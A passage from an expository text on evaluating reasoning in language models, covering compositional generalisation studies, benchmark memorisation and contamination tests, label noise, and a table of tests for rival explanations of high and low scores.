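- The task is computation by fixed rules. Reasoning models choose between approaches and change direction, which the letter task never requires.
- The study does not compare the models with people, who also rely on templates and do worse outside their own field.

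The objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because Zhao and colleagues also report similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning on the letter tasks. The comparison with people seems weak for this task, since someone who can move one letter to the end of a word can usually do it twice. The objection about choice is the strongest. Failing to combine two fixed operations is a real weakness, but it does not show how a model would handle a science question it can approach in several ways.

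The models also learned the unseen combinations quickly once examples of them, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, were added. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend on similar patterns in their training data. It could also mean that the models already had nearly all of the required ability and lacked only an example of the combination.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more favourable result. Their models trained on short or restricted chains of symbolic operations and then solved longer, unseen combinations, while models trained without intermediate steps failed. The models had to write down the current state at each step, with everything needed for the next one. The paper also proves a limit on the error:

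expected loss on the whole task ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (sum of the expected losses on the single steps)

Here B is the largest possible loss and k is the number of tokens written per step. The multiplier does not grow with the number of steps, so a model that is accurate on each step can be accurate on a combination it has never seen.

The proof assumes that the single steps in the new task resemble those in training. If they do not, it adds another error term. This may explain why the two studies disagree, because the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had not seen a second move follow a first. A developer should report whether the target contains new kinds of step or only new combinations of familiar ones. The intermediate conclusions in an entailment tree also record the current state, but one-step tests omit them.

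### Memory of the test

A model that saw the test questions in pretraining may remember the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems for which they did.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 |
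| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems after reading only the first 60% of each one. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same contrast between old and new problems for other Qwen models.

s1 and LIMO are both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 models, which may have memorised some test problems. Memorisation could explain a gain from fine-tuning, even though the base model has the same memories, because training can make them easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answer, and its MATH500 score still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. However, memorisation cannot easily explain all of the gain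 from the s1.1 traces, because the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model also improved on AIME25, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5.

The completion test produces both false positives and false negatives. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) applied it to seven models, using 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 as a control. When given 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, often because only a stock request such as "Find m+n" remained. They never did so when given 40% or 60%. Failure to complete a problem is also weak evidence that a model has not seen it. The R1-Distill models complete almost no MATH500 problems, although they are derived from Qwen2.5-Math models that complete many. They may still benefit from having seen the problems, even if they cannot recite them.

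A search for exact copies also misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) estimates that about 4 in every 10,000 training items are reworded duplicates of benchmark items. Fine-tuning on duplicates at that rate raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by 10 to 11 points, even on questions with no duplicate in the training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* similarly distinguishes seeing the test questions from seeing many questions of the same type. A model trained on 10,000 similar problems may solve a new one by completing a familiar pattern.

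Exact copies of school science questions seem to be rare in training data. *FLUX* (2026) found one OpenBookQA question and 66 from ARC, the source of EntailmentBank's questions, in a search of about 62 million documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports only 10 ARC questions in each of two other training collections. T5 and GPT-4 were trained on different collections, so these results are only a rough guide. Copied questions also matter less in the ranking tests, which supply the correct answer. Memorisation would help there only if a model's training data included the crowdworkers' labels showing which chains they approved. GPT-4's could have, because those labels have been public since 2020.

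### Why a low score can mislead

A low score on a new dataset, like a high one, may not reflect how well the system reasons. The system may have lacked the facts it needed, as FAME probably did on OpenBookQA. It may have given its answer in the wrong form, as the navigation model did when it kept using compass directions. The scoring rule may also have marked a valid explanation wrong, as it did when METGEN reached the right conclusion about the full moon in two steps instead of one.

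Noisy labels also lower scores. Two workers agreed 74% of the time on whether an eQASC chain was valid. If each worker errs independently with probability e, and is equally likely to err on valid and invalid chains, then e² + (1 − e)² = 0.74. This makes e about 0.15, and a majority of three workers would be wrong about 6% of the time. Because most chains are invalid, about a fifth of the chains labelled valid would actually be invalid. A perfect judge of explanations would then lose some points, but not enough to explain a P@1 of 0.55. The true error rate could be higher, since workers may share misunderstandings and Jhamtani and Clark counted ties as invalid.

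A system can score lower on newer problems because it doesn't finish them. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a model that solved 58.5% of older AIME problems but only 36.7% of those from 2025. It reached an answer on only 11 of the 30 problems from 2025, and all 11 answers were correct. The newer problems may have been harder for it to finish, so the lower score does not show that it solved the older ones from memory.

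Fine-tuning on a small part of the target dataset can help show whether an unfamiliar format is affecting the score. Trivedi and colleagues did this with 1% and 5% of their altered questions, and the results hardly changed, so the format was probably not responsible for XLNet's behaviour. If the score rises sharply, the system may have needed only to learn the form of the task. The fine-tuned score is no longer zero-shot, so the developer should report the scores from before and after fine-tuning.

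The table lists tests for explanations of high and low scores.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| High score from word overlap | Compare valid and invalid chains with equal overlap | The system prefers the valid chain well over half the time |
| High score from a single fact | Hide each fact in turn | The score falls close to chance |
| High score from the style of the facts | Hide the hypothesis | The score falls close to chance |
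| High score from familiar wording | Make edits that keep the chain valid and edits that break it | Predictions change only when the chain breaks |
| High score from a pattern in how the dataset was built | Test on targets built by other methods | The lead over simple baselines remains |
| High score from memory of the test | Use questions written or generated after training | The lead over simple baselines remains |
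| Low score from missing facts | Supply the necessary facts | The score stays low |
| Low score from an unfamiliar format | Fine-tune on about 1% of the target | The score stays low |
| Low score from bad labels or a strict scoring rule | Have careful raters judge a sample of the failures | The raters reject them too |
| Low score from unfinished outputs | Score the finished outputs separately | The finished outputs are also wrong |
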